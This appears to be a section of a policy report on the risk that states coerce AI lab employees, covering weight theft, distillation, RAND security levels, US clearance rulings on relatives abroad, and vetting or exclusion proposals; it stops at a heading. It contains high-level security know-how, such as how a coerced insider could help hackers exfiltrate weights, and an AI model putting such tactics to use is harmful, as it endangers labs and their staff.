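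But distillation cannot reproduce a whole model. Helen Toner (2026), who leads CSET and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training. It also requires access to the model. All the campaigns Anthropic described targeted models on general release, and the company had seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the general public.

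A lab that withholds a model therefore gives other states a reason to steal it. Andrew Lohn told a congressional commission that China would have to steal Mythos to learn what it can do (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026). Anthropic made a similar point in its August 2026 risk report, according to a security blogger's reading (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Stealing the weights becomes more attractive as the company checks customers more strictly and blocks distillation.

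Hacking would usually be the next choice. Toner told the senators that in 2023 an attacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of how it develops its technology. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading US labs. AI is making such operations easier. Anthropic described a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system.

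The best reason for an intelligence service to approach a lab's staff is that much of the lab's know-how exists only in their heads. Lohn thinks this is changing, because companies are writing down how they work so that AI agents can use the information. If he is right, hackers will be able to copy knowledge that a service once had to get from an engineer.

China can get the same knowledge legally by hiring researchers, and its talent programs already pay for it. Toner said that the insights labs guard most closely can often be stated in a few sentences, and that researchers frequently take them from one employer to another. If the public learned that Chinese officers had threatened one engineer's father, hundreds of other engineers might cancel their visits home and turn down Chinese job offers. That risk is China's strongest reason to avoid threats, though a provincial security officer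 with a target to meet may not consider it.

### When a threat would make sense

Payment was the usual inducement in the known cases at technology companies, and an officer who can pay has good reason to try that first. But a lab engineer whose stock is worth millions of dollars is unlikely to risk prison for $50,000, while her wealth doesn't make it harder to threaten her father. Threats therefore suit a service that needs something it cannot hack, copy or buy from someone else. The service must also know of an employee with both access to what it needs and parents within its reach, and few employees will have both.

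An officer could also ask the engineer to help hackers steal the weights instead of stealing them herself. She might approve a login request, connect a device, or name the administrator who controls access. She may find this easier to justify to herself than theft, and it would take only a few minutes. This is probably the most likely way for coercion to lead to the theft of a model.

States also differ in how much they need threats. China has by far the most researchers' relatives within reach, but it can use all five methods, so it depends least on any one of them. Russia has capable hackers, and Saudi Arabia has money and jobs to offer. Iran can offer much less, and its scientists have described officials demanding their help during visits home. An Iranian engineer at a lab may therefore face a higher risk of threats than a Chinese colleague, although Iran would find it much harder to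 use stolen weights.

Lohn also told the commission that the Chinese Communist Party had "tempted or coerced AI researchers to China", citing Thousand Talents as the temptation and Operation Fox Hunt as the coercion. But Fox Hunt pursues fugitives, and Lohn named no AI researcher it had brought back.

### What the labs' defences would stop

The usual yardstick for a lab's security is a five-level scale that RAND, an American research organisation, published in 2024. It rates how well a company protects its model weights:

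1. Level 1 should stop amateurs.
2. Level 2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets.
3. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
4. Level 4 should stop the ordinary operations of the most capable states.
5. Level 5 should stop most of those states' highest-priority operations.

The insider at level 3 acts without a government's help. A coerced engineer has the same access, but an intelligence service can tell her what to take and how to hide it. Protection against her would therefore require level 4 or 5.

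In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said publicly that neither was fully at level 3 (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026)). OpenAI replied that it protects its models with several layers of security, and Anthropic replied that defending against states requires cooperation with government (ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026)).

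In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic excluded two groups from what its protections are meant to stop: state programs that specifically target the company, including through "insider compromise", and "sophisticated insiders". It defines the second group as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The term therefore covers an engineer with the right permissions even if she has never deceived anyone. According to rud.is, the August report kept the exclusion and added that no frontier developer meets the higher standard.

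The weights are still guarded. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to them and limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. Toner put the size of a leading model at several terabytes. If the limit were 10 megabytes a second (an invented figure), a five-terabyte file would take almost six days to copy, giving a security team time to notice. It is hard to judge how well the ten listed controls work, because the August report redacts caveats about six of them without identifying which six.

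Less is public about defences at other labs. Jeremie Harris and Edouard Harris, who run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, wrote *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). In it, a former OpenAI researcher describes a flaw that would have let any employee copy model weights out undetected. The researcher said the flaw went unfixed for months and did not know whether OpenAI ever fixed it.

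None of these controls can stop employees from telling someone what they know. Current and former lab researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight can make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert can explain it to another in ten minutes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that the secrets spies want may be only a few lines of code (Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies*). But such insights are rare, and few employees know one at any given time. The officer in the living room would not understand the explanation, so his service would have to put an expert on the call.

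### Claims that spies are already inside

Jacob Coxon, who spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of self-improving AI. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that he said on a podcast some weeks later that China already had spies in both companies, and that he was "90%" sure. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar "90% seguro"* (2026) reports that he said colleagues discussed the subject, sometimes as a joke. He named nobody and said he did not want a witch hunt. He called for stricter vetting and said a ban on Chinese citizens would probably come, which would be sad because they were his friends.

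Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible. 聯合新聞網's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜* notes that Coxon offered no evidence. Triolo's objection has force because listeners cannot identify a spy and can only suspect people by nationality. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 illustrated the problem when it reported on the interview and said that nearly 40 percent of employees at American AI labs are Chinese. This figure is again MacroPolo's 38 percent, which counts first degrees, not lab staff.

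Still, Coxon's number is less extreme than it sounds. Suppose the two companies together employ 10,000 people, each with a 1 in 4,300 chance of working for Chinese intelligence. There is then about a 90 percent chance that at least one of them does, even though more than 99.9 percent of the staff are innocent. The rate would have to be somewhat higher for both companies to be likely to have a spy. Someone can therefore believe Coxon and still have no reason to suspect any particular colleague. The claim also covers paid and willing spies, so it doesn't show how many people China has threatened.

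Others with inside knowledge have reached similar conclusions. Amodei said in 2025 that he assumed some foreign attempts to get sensitive information had succeeded. Harris and Harris, who interviewed more than 100 specialists, wrote that all the leading American labs were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". Most of their sources are anonymous, and people in a small industry may be repeating one another's suspicions, so their agreement is some evidence, but weaker than their number would suggest.

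China's progress in AI cannot settle whether the state coerces lab staff. Toner warned the senators that Chinese scientists and engineers are innovative, and that it would be a mistake to make policy as if their advances came solely from theft. A lack of visible copying is equally weak evidence that no theft has occurred, because a state that had stolen a method might well use it quietly. Yet in 2024 a lab's security official dismissed the risk of Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's work, an insider told Edouard Harris (The Washington Times (2024)).

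### Public accounts of pressure on lab staff

The most detailed public claim about coercion comes from Harris and Harris. Intelligence professionals told them that China escalates threats in an established sequence, beginning with small penalties, such as limiting relatives' health care or careers, then moving to seizing property, imprisoning relatives or making them disappear, and intimidating people in the United States. The early steps resemble what Amnesty International's interviewees described, so the sequence is believable as an account of Chinese methods.

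Their one concrete story concerns students. A former senior national security official told them that when the power went out in a Berkeley dormitory, the Chinese students there panicked because they had to check in at set times and feared that missing a check-in would hurt their families, for example by delaying a mother's insulin. The official had heard this from counterintelligence staff, who had heard it from the student in charge of the dormitory, so the story may have changed along the way. It is also hard to believe that all the Chinese students in a dormitory were under such close control and none of them ever said so publicly.

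Harris and Harris do not describe any case of a state threatening a lab employee, although they redacted parts of the published version. A senior researcher told them that well over half of researchers at the leading labs were foreign-born, but this is one person's impression and is not evidence of threats. There is strong evidence that China pressures families, but the claim that it has done so to a frontier lab's staff is so far an inference from that evidence.

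### A worked estimate

The yearly chance of successful coercion depends on how many staff know or can reach something that would save a rival months of work, and what share of them have close relatives within a coercing state's reach. It also depends on the chance that the state threatens any one of those staff members in a year, the chance that a threatened person complies, and the chance that a person who complies delivers what the state wants.

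No public source gives these numbers for the leading labs, so every figure in the table is an assumption. The last two columns show the yearly chance of at least one success if the factor in that row takes its low or high value and the others stay at their middle values.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Result at low | Result at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with decisive access, all leading US labs | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.22% | 2.2% |
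| Share with close relatives in reach | 10% | 20% | 40% | 0.37% | 1.5% |
| Yearly chance of a threat, per exposed person | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.07% | 7.2% |
| Chance of compliance | 5% | 15% | 40% | 0.25% | 2.0% |
| Chance of delivery | 10% | 25% | 60% | 0.30% | 1.8% |

With the middle values, 200 people are exposed, and a state threatens one of them about every five years. Multiplying that rate by the chances of compliance and delivery gives 0.0075 successes a year, or about one every 130 years. The chance of at least one success is roughly 0.75 percent in a single year and 4 percent over five years.

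The estimated share of staff with relatives in reach starts from The Economist's finding that 15 percent of GPT-5's credited contributors had a Chinese degree, with some allowance for other countries and for in-laws. The leaked Meta list, on which half the researchers came from China, supports the high value. The compliance figures are low because the engineer would be committing a serious crime, and she can stall or ask for help. The range for delivery is wide because describing a method is much easier than copying weights.

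The yearly chance of a threat affects the estimate most, because its low and high values differ by a factor of 100, while no other factor varies by more than 10. It is also the only factor the state sets directly, so it would probably rise if hacking and distillation became harder. The estimate ranges from one success in about 67,000 years, with all five factors at their low values, to almost three a year, with all five at their high values. Either extreme would require every guess to be wrong in the same direction.

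The factors are also linked, because a careful intelligence service would threaten fewer people but choose those most likely to give in, lowering one factor and raising another. Correcting the old espionage figures for uncaught spies does not help either, since those figures measure the share of known spies who were coerced, not the chance that a particular engineer is threatened.

The absence of public cases is some evidence against the highest estimates of how often states threaten staff, but almost none against the rest. Suppose one threat in 20 becomes public. If staff numbers, relatives and threats were all at their high values, states would make 12 threats a year, and the chance of hearing about none of them in three years would be about 16 percent. At the middle values, it would be 97 percent.

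What the state asks for matters nearly as much as how often it threatens. Suppose it wants model weights, only 100 people have the necessary access, and 5 percent of those who comply succeed. With the other middle values unchanged, the yearly chance of success falls to about 0.015 percent. If the state asks only who works on the new model and who is unhappy, perhaps 5,000 employees could answer. If 40 percent of those threatened comply and 90 percent of those who comply deliver, the yearly chance is about 30 percent. On these assumptions, a lab that worries only about its weights is guarding against the much less likely of the two results.

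### What would change the estimate

An anonymous survey would be the most useful new evidence. If labs asked 1,000 employees with relatives in coercive states whether an official had threatened them in the past year, and none said yes, the true rate would very probably be below 0.3 percent. (The rule of thumb for zero cases is three divided by the number of people asked.) That would lower the 7.2 percent in the table to about 2.2 percent. Three or four credible reports would put the rate above the middle value. Frightened people may not answer honestly even in an anonymous survey, so a result of zero would deserve less trust than a few reports.

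A prosecution in which investigators recovered an officer's threatening messages to a lab employee would also raise the estimate. So would separate reports from staff at several labs that police had asked their parents what they do at work. Evidence that officials would let an engineer's spouse travel only if the engineer cooperated would be more worrying. In each case, the estimate would rise much less if officials had demanded silence rather than secrets.

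The estimate should fall if labs cut the number of people who can reach decisive material. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) proposes that companies give regulators a confidential count of staff at each level of access and report whether employees who believe someone is targeting them have a confidential way to say so. These disclosures would replace one of the five guesses with an actual count and give regulators a first basis for estimating another.

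If a lab's computer security reached level 4, a coerced employee would find it harder to deliver model weights, but a state that could no longer hack in would have more reason to threaten someone. Rosen said stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks and restricting what employees can reach. Restricting access would reduce the number of people worth threatening, but isolation alone would not.

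## How do security clearances weigh relatives abroad, and can an AI lab use the same method?

US clearance rules treat a close relative in a hostile country as a reason to refuse access to secrets unless the applicant shows that the tie poses no risk. Recent decisions suggest that applicants who often speak to parents in China will find this very hard to show, however loyal they are. An AI lab can copy some of the method, mainly the practice of checking people more closely when they could do more damage, but it lacks the government's intelligence files, judges and legal exemptions. The method assesses only how exposed someone is to coercion, so it will rarely catch an employee whom a state is already threatening.

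### The rules on foreign ties

US federal agencies use the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (SEAD 4), a directive that took effect in June 2017, to assess employees and contractors who need clearances. The 13 guidelines cover subjects such as debt, drugs and dishonesty. Relatives abroad fall under Guideline B, on foreign influence, which covers divided allegiance and also the risk that a foreign interest could pressure or coerce people, even if they are entirely loyal.

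An official first looks for conditions that may disqualify the applicant. Guideline B has nine, and these matter most for someone with family abroad:

- contact with a foreign relative, friend or colleague that creates a "heightened risk" of exploitation, pressure or coercion
- connections that could set the applicant's wish to help someone abroad against the duty to protect secrets
- living with someone whose ties create a heightened risk
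- substantial property or business interests abroad
- signs that a foreign country's representatives are trying to make the applicant more vulnerable

The official then considers six mitigating conditions. A relative's position and country may make it unlikely that the applicant would have to choose between that person and the United States. The foreign tie may be so slight, or the applicant's American ties so deep, that the applicant would be expected to choose the United States. Contact may be both casual and infrequent, or the foreign property too minor to serve as leverage. The official also gives credit for foreign contacts on approved government business, and for promptly reporting contacts, requests or threats.

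The last step is the whole-person judgment, in which the official weighs everything known about the applicant, favourable and unfavourable. One of its nine listed factors is the potential for pressure, coercion or duress. A single serious problem can still justify a refusal.

The government needs only "substantial evidence" of a disqualifying condition, which courts define as more than a scintilla but less than a preponderance. Applicants usually supply that evidence themselves when they list their relatives on the clearance form. They then have to explain or outweigh the concern, and any remaining doubt counts against them. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said that nobody has a right to a clearance and that officials should err, if they must, on the side of denial.

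Guideline C, on foreign preference, concerns what applicants have done, such as seeking a post in a foreign government or hiding a foreign passport. A second citizenship does not disqualify anyone by itself. ClearanceJobs (2017), a recruitment site for cleared workers, called the revision of Guideline C the only major change in the 2017 rules. Under the old rules, an applicant lost her case before the Department of Defense (2012) partly because she held a current Iranian passport. Her relatively strong family ties to Iran also counted against her, as they would today.

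### What decided the published cases

Defence contractors' employees who face refusal of a security clearance can ask the Defense Department's hearings office for a hearing before a judge. *DOHA Hearings*, a guide on a job site for cleared workers, explains that they receive a written statement of reasons and can appeal. The government can appeal too. The office publishes its decisions without the applicants' names, so outsiders can see how judges assess applicants with parents in Shanghai or Moscow.

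Much depends on whether the relatives create a "heightened risk", meaning more than the normal risk of having family under a foreign government. The government does not always prove this. In another case, the Department of Defense (2018) failed to establish any ground for disqualification under Guideline B. But Foreman (2025), in *ISCR Case No. 23-02826*, called heightened risk a "relatively low standard", and having relatives in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea will usually meet it. The office's Appeal Board says applicants with relatives in hostile countries then face a "very heavy burden" of persuasion. The board counts those four countries as hostile, and any other whose policies consistently threaten US security.

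Two judges reached opposite results on similar Chinese families. In *ISCR Case No. 17-03450*, Judge Katauskas (2018) granted a clearance to a 47-year-old computing project manager, even though her father-in-law was a retired general in a provincial force. Her 85-year-old father had taught semiconductor materials at a government institute and drew a state pension. She phoned her parents every week but had visited only three times in 20 years. Katauskas relied on the relatives' age and long retirement and on the manager's strong ties to the United States, where she had about $2 million in assets, compared with none in China.

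In July 2026, Harvey refused a clearance to a 44-year-old mechanical engineer because officials could threaten his retired parents to coerce him (*ISCR Case No. 25-01093*). His mother had worked at a hospital's front desk, and his father, who was in poor health after a stroke, had been a government clerk. The engineer spoke to them once or twice a week and had visited China four times since 2018. His wife and three daughters were American citizens, and his colleagues praised his honesty. Harvey wrote that the decision had nothing to do with the engineer's loyalty.

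The facts slightly favoured the project manager, because she had been a citizen for 11 years and the engineer for only four. The engineer also expected to inherit a flat in China, though he planned to sell it. But the judges also disagreed about whether a parent's retirement lowers the risk. Katauskas thought long retirement made it less likely that the project manager would have to choose between her family and the United States, whereas Harvey pointed out that the Chinese government could stop a pension to put pressure on a son. Harvey's view fits the evidence on coercion better, because Chinese students told Amnesty International that officials had threatened their relatives' retirement benefits. Katauskas also did not mention the very heavy burden, which Harvey treated as decisive.

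The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' Appeal Board has recently reversed several judges who granted clearances. *ISCR Case No. 22-02603* (2026) concerned an American-born man in his mid-twenties who grew up in Taiwan. The judge thought he could hold a clearance because his parents were retired and had no government connections, but the board replied that relatives' obscurity is not a meaningful measure of risk. The board was right, at least about China, where police found one anonymous protester's father within hours.

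A spouse's family counts as well, because the board presumes that applicants feel affection for their in-laws. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 24-02470* (2026), the applicant's wife cut her video calls with her parents in China from every week or two to about once a month because she worried that he would lose his job. The judge treated her contact as minimal and granted the clearance. The board reversed the decision, reasoning that calling less often had not changed the relationship.

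The possibility that relatives could leave does not help an applicant either. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 24-00750* (2025) involved a man from Hong Kong who had served eight years in the US military reserve. The judge had granted him a clearance, stressing that his parents held a form of British nationality and could move to Britain. The board called this speculative and reversed the grant. Relatives who have already left are treated differently. The mechanical engineer's parents-in-law, who were farmers, had moved to the United States and become permanent residents, and Harvey resolved the concerns about them in the engineer's favour.

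| Decision | Relatives abroad | Contact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Parents and in-laws in China | Weekly calls to parents | Granted |
| May 2025 | Parents in Hong Kong | Several times a month | Grant reversed |
| June 2025 | Father in Taiwan | Rare | Granted |
| February 2026 | Parents in Taiwan | Mother weekly, father monthly | Grant reversed |
| February 2026 | Wife's parents and cousins in China | Parents every week or two, then monthly | Grant reversed |
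| July 2026 | Parents in China | Once or twice a week | Denied |

The applicant who succeeded in June 2025, a linguist, was barely on speaking terms with her father and described their relationship as toxic. She sent him $680 a month to "keep him off the streets", and Foreman accepted that this obligation created a heightened risk, but she also had an American husband and two children. The system therefore favours people who do not get on with their parents, which is uncomfortable but logical, because a threat to a parent works only on someone who cares about the parent.

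Outcomes also vary in cases involving Russia and Iran. Harvey (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00963*, denied a clearance to an applicant with connections to Russia, and the Appeal Board upheld the decision that June. Hale (2023), in *ISCR Case No. 22-00259*, granted one to an applicant with family members in Iran, so having relatives there does not automatically disqualify an applicant.

Clearance applicants can end business ties more easily than ties to family abroad, such as a mother in Shanghai. Hale (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00122*, granted a clearance to a Spanish-born professor who had founded companies with two Chinese former students and had advised Spanish government bodies. The professor had resigned from two Spanish advisory boards within two weeks of the hearing.

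The government does not publish how often it refuses clearances to people with relatives in a particular country. ClearanceJobs lists foreign influence and foreign contacts among the top causes of denial and revocation, but gives no figures. The published cases can't be used to calculate a denial rate either, because they begin only after officials have raised an objection. They leave out everyone the government cleared without a dispute and everyone who gave up or never applied.

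### Access for non-citizens

Only US citizens can hold a full clearance. A foreign engineer can get at most a limited access authorization, which lets a non-citizen with rare skills see specific classified information for a specific contract. The employer must show that no suitable citizen is readily available. The authorization covers information only up to Secret, the middle of the three classification levels.

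Executive Order 12968, the 1995 order on access to classified information, adds two conditions. Investigators must be able to check the person's previous ten years, and the person may see only what the United States would be willing to release to their country of citizenship. A British researcher could meet both conditions, but a Chinese, Russian or Iranian citizen almost certainly could not, because the United States would release next to nothing to those governments. A lab that copied this route would therefore be screening people by citizenship. A Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in California would fail, while a British citizen with parents in Shanghai might pass.

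### Assignment restrictions at the State Department

The State Department used to grant some diplomats a clearance with an assignment restriction, which barred them from serving in a particular country or working on its affairs, often because they had relatives there. Andy Kim, now a US senator, was a State Department official when he received a letter barring him from work on Korea, which he had not applied to do.

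Asian American diplomats objected that the restrictions fell heavily on them, that the department explained its reasons poorly, and that it was wasting the language skills it had hired them for. In 2016 Congress required the department to let employees appeal. In March 2023 Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, announced that the department would stop attaching these restrictions to clearances. It kept a separate review of assignments to countries where the threat from foreign intelligence services is high.

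A lab might be tempted to copy the State Department's old system because it could keep a valued researcher while barring her from, say, the model weights. The idea is reasonable, and Guideline B cases can end similarly, since SEAD 4 lets officials grant a clearance on condition of extra monitoring or restricted access. The main problems at the State Department were secrecy and the lack of a good way to contest a restriction, and a company could easily repeat them.

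### The engineer in San Francisco under Guideline B

Suppose the engineer whose father had a visit from a polite officer has since become an American citizen, and her lab wins a defence contract for which she needs a clearance. Her parents live in Shanghai, where her father draws a pension from the state university that employed him. She calls them every week. Her grandmother left her a flat in Shanghai worth $600,000, and she has $4 million in savings and stock in the United States (both figures are invented).

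The government's part of the case takes a few minutes, and all the evidence comes from her own form. Her weekly calls to her parents in China create a heightened risk, and her wish to protect them could conflict with her duty to protect secrets. The flat is a substantial foreign property interest.

She can probably resolve the concern about the flat, which is about 13 percent of her wealth, by selling it or saying that she would accept its loss. The calls are harder to explain because the Appeal Board has treated contact every two or three months as frequent, and it presumes that contact with close relatives is not casual. If she starts calling less often now, the board will discount the change.

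Her remaining argument is her life in America, where she has a good job, a home and friends. The mechanical engineer had all of those, plus a wife and three daughters, and he still lost his case. Her father's obscurity will not help her, and his pension gives the Chinese government something to take away. A judge who reasoned as Katauskas did in 2018 might well clear her. Judging by the decisions of 2025 and 2026, she would probably lose, though the judge would say that the decision did not reflect on her loyalty.

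If she discloses the officer's visit, it is a sign that a foreign state is trying to make her more vulnerable, which is another disqualifying condition. Reporting it promptly earns her credit under a mitigating condition, but her parents are still in Shanghai. If she hides it and investigators find out, her dishonesty also counts against her under Guideline E.

The same analysis would raise concerns about her American-born colleague with in-laws in Chengdu. Guideline B is more accurate here than the talent statistics or a ban based on passports, because it depends on who is within a state's reach. Its weakness is that a loyal applicant can do very little to change the result. The rules call for weighing the whole person, but applicants who are close to parents in a hostile country face a very heavy burden, and good character does almost nothing to help them meet it.

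### What a private lab lacks

A government investigator can interview an applicant's neighbours and search intelligence files. Guideline B has a disqualifying condition for counterintelligence information about the applicant. A lab can ask its employees questions and buy a background check, but neither is likely to reveal that a particular university official in Shanghai works with the Ministry of State Security.

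A lab also has no equivalent of the hearings office. A contractor who is refused a clearance gets written reasons, a hearing before a judge and an appeal, while an AI researcher whose employer quietly moves her off a project may get only a meeting with her manager. Published decisions let outsiders notice when judges treat similar people differently, as they did in 2018 and 2026. Outsiders could not make that comparison for a company's internal decisions.

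Employment law is another obstacle. Federal and Californian law prohibit discrimination by national origin, so a lab that marked staff down for having parents in China would risk lawsuits. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal statute, has an exception for jobs that require a clearance under a statute or executive order, but a company's own scheme would not qualify.

California also regulates background checks. According to Just Security, the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires an employer that commissions a report on someone from an outside firm to disclose the inquiry, get written consent and offer a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a non-profit that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates should not see counterintelligence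 assessments. But withholding an assessment prevents the candidate from correcting mistakes in it, such as confusion with someone of the same name.

### Proposals for vetting lab staff

Most proposals would concentrate on the people who can do the most damage. Just Security sorts lab staff into three groups by the harm their access could cause. For the bottom group, which includes most employees, it recommends only status checks and screening against government lists. The middle group, such as people who query unreleased models, would face a review of their foreign contacts. The few in the top group would answer a detailed questionnaire modelled on SEAD 4, and the lab would keep checking them while they held the role. The SL5 Standard, which a task force drafted for the top level of RAND's security scale, similarly proposes vetting, monitoring and access controls that become stricter as access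 grows.

Tiered vetting would spare most employees an intrusive investigation, and the government already grades its own jobs by the damage their holders could do. But it protects the weights much better than it protects what people know. An intelligence officer who wants to know who is working on the new model, or who is unhappy, can ask any of the thousands of people in the bottom tier. Such demands were also the most likely to succeed in the worked estimate for the leading labs.

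The proposed model for the middle group is the "substantive contacts" test in US arms-export rules. Under those rules, nationality alone does not bar someone from controlled technical data. Certain transfers are allowed if a company screens its staff for regular travel to listed countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, business ties there, or other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion. Screening for conduct is better than screening for nationality, but a weekly call to a father in Shanghai is continuing contact with a Chinese national. A lab that applied the test literally would flag the engineer and almost every colleague who phones home to China. It would have to distinguish a parent from a business partner or an official, and the parent is the one through whom a state could coerce her.

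National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, from early June 2026, offers a way around some of these problems. According to Just Security, it directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with any AI company that wants help protecting its best models, which may include help with vetting staff. A week later the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, so companies had reason to wonder which policy would last.

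Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the Californian procedures for a narrow set of AI jobs. Labs would then benefit from a search of intelligence files, which they cannot do themselves. But this would also recreate the State Department's old problem in a private company, because an employee could lose her role over a recommendation that neither she nor her manager could examine. A workable version would need at least a written summary of the reasons and an independent person who can overturn the decision, as defence contractors have.

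*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Its agenda includes "personnel vetting adapted for access to sensitive AI capabilities", but the participants did not rate vetting among the ten most important areas. They ranked sharing threat intelligence with the labs second. That might help a coerced employee more than vetting would, since a lab that knows how officers approach people can warn its staff what to expect.

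### Exposure and coercion

Nearly all the facts in a Guideline B case, such as where the parents live, how often the family talks and who owns the flat, measure a person's exposure to foreign pressure. If a police officer visited the parents in Shanghai, none of these facts would change. The visit would not appear in the government's continuing checks on cleared staff either, because they mostly search records such as arrests, debts and court cases.

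Having close relatives within a coercing state's reach is a weak sign of coercion. The middle values in the worked estimate assume that 200 of 1,000 people with decisive access have such relatives, and that each of the 200 has a one-in-1,000 chance of being threatened in a given year. A screen that found all 200 would therefore flag 199 or 200 people whom nobody had threatened that year. Even if threats were ten times as common, about 198 of the 200 would not have been threatened. The screen would also miss most other spies, since 124 of the 209 people in the American espionage database had no relatives abroad.

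Knowing which employees are exposed is still useful, even though exposure does not show that anyone has been coerced. A lab could use the same 200 names to decide whom to warn before a trip and whom to offer a confidential contact, and a mistake would then mean an unnecessary conversation for an employee. If the lab uses the names to remove people from projects, a mistake could end someone's career, and on these figures almost every removal in a given year would be a mistake.

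The government can tolerate that error rate because the law tells it to resolve doubts against the applicant and because it can usually find another cleared citizen. The Appeal Board asks whether relatives could foreseeably become a means of coercion, and parents in China could. A lab instead has to ask how likely coercion is and what else it could do about the risk.

The duty to report is one part of the clearance system that can detect coercion. A companion directive, SEAD 3, requires cleared people to report attempts to blackmail or coerce them into revealing classified information, and Guideline B counts a prompt report in their favour. A private lab could adopt this duty immediately, without investigators or a list of relatives, but it works only if the employee speaks up. SEAD 4 also has officials consider suspending a person's clearance while they look into a reported threat. An engineer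 who expects a suspension has a reason not to report that an officer visited her father.

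## What is gained and lost by excluding foreign researchers?

Barring citizens of coercive states from a lab's most sensitive work would make those employees far less useful to an officer who threatened their families. On the middle guesses used earlier for the leading labs, it would also remove more than a thousand innocent people from that work for each coerced insider it prevented, and it would leave many employees who are exposed to coercion in place. Most of the evidence on the harm of exclusion comes from universities. It clearly shows that official scrutiny frightened Chinese-born scientists, but the evidence that it drove them away is much weaker.

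### The case for exclusion

An officer cannot force a researcher to copy a file that the researcher cannot open. Exclusion is simpler than any other defence because it does not depend on the lab noticing a threat or on the researcher having the courage to report one.

Vetting also happens too early to catch coercion that begins after hiring. A lab checks an engineer when it hires her, but an officer may visit her father three years later, and nothing in her file would have predicted the visit.

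A well-known rule barring Chinese citizens at American labs from secret work might even protect their families, because an officer in Shanghai would have less reason to visit an engineer's father. The officer could still ask who works on the new model, though, and the engineer would lose much of her career.

Republican senators made the fullest version of the argument for exclusion in a January 2026 letter about the Energy Department's national laboratories, reproduced in *Lankford, Cotton, and Colleagues Urge Department of Energy to Ban Chinese Nationals* from Senator James Lankford's office. About 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting permanent residents, were approved for access to the laboratories' sites, information or technology in fiscal year 2024. The senators argued that the department's counterintelligence office cannot vet so many people, that China hides links to the Communist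 Party, and that the regime can compel even a scientist who has no such links. The last point is the strongest, since it would hold even if vetting were perfect. But the senators also wrote that Chinese nationals "will turn everything they know over to the CCP", and gave no evidence for that.

In August 2026 members of Congress took up the GATE Act, a bill that would bar Chinese, Russian, Iranian, North Korean and Cuban nationals from all US national laboratories, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026).

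### What defence firms already do

Defence contractors and chipmakers have restricted foreign staff for decades. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A firm may need a licence for that employee, and must keep her away from the controlled work while the application is pending. No general exception covers Chinese nationals, and the government's policy is to deny licences for sharing weapons-related technical data with them.

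This precedent gives only limited support for excluding foreign researchers, because the rules govern access to particular controlled items, and firms use written plans to keep most of their foreign staff employed on everything else. An article in Just Security argues that AI labs should do the same. Because a lab's internal model can produce controlled information, the article recommends logging employees' questions and the model's answers. This approach would probably keep Chinese nationals out of tests designed to draw weapons knowledge from a model, but not away from models in general.

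### Who wants it for AI labs

After the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and Shaun Maguire, an investor at Sequoia Capital, renewed calls for the industry to focus on hiring US citizens. Infobae's *El arresto de un ingeniero de OpenAI reavivó temores sobre la contratación* (2026), a Washington Post story in Spanish, reports that Maguire accused Silicon Valley of extreme naivety about foreign espionage. In March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had written in court papers that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic arose partly from concern about the company's reliance on staff with ties to China.

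Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, wants more scrutiny of foreign nationals at AI companies. Mint's *AI national security threat* quotes her saying that nobody needs to steal a whole model, because just learning what a company is working on and with whom is useful. This is an awkward argument for exclusion, because a rule based on it would have to cover nearly every job at the company.

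In April 2026, Katrina Mulligan, of OpenAI's national security team, called foreign hires a national strategic asset and asked for a fast track to citizenship for them. Citizenship would solve the lab's problem with export rules, but a foreign government could still pressure an engineer's parents if they live in that country.

A company cannot simply decide to hire only citizens. US immigration law lets an employer turn down someone who needs a work visa, but generally forbids refusing a refugee or a recent permanent resident for not being a citizen, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship. Luckey and Maguire's proposal would therefore need the government's help.

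### The order of June 2026
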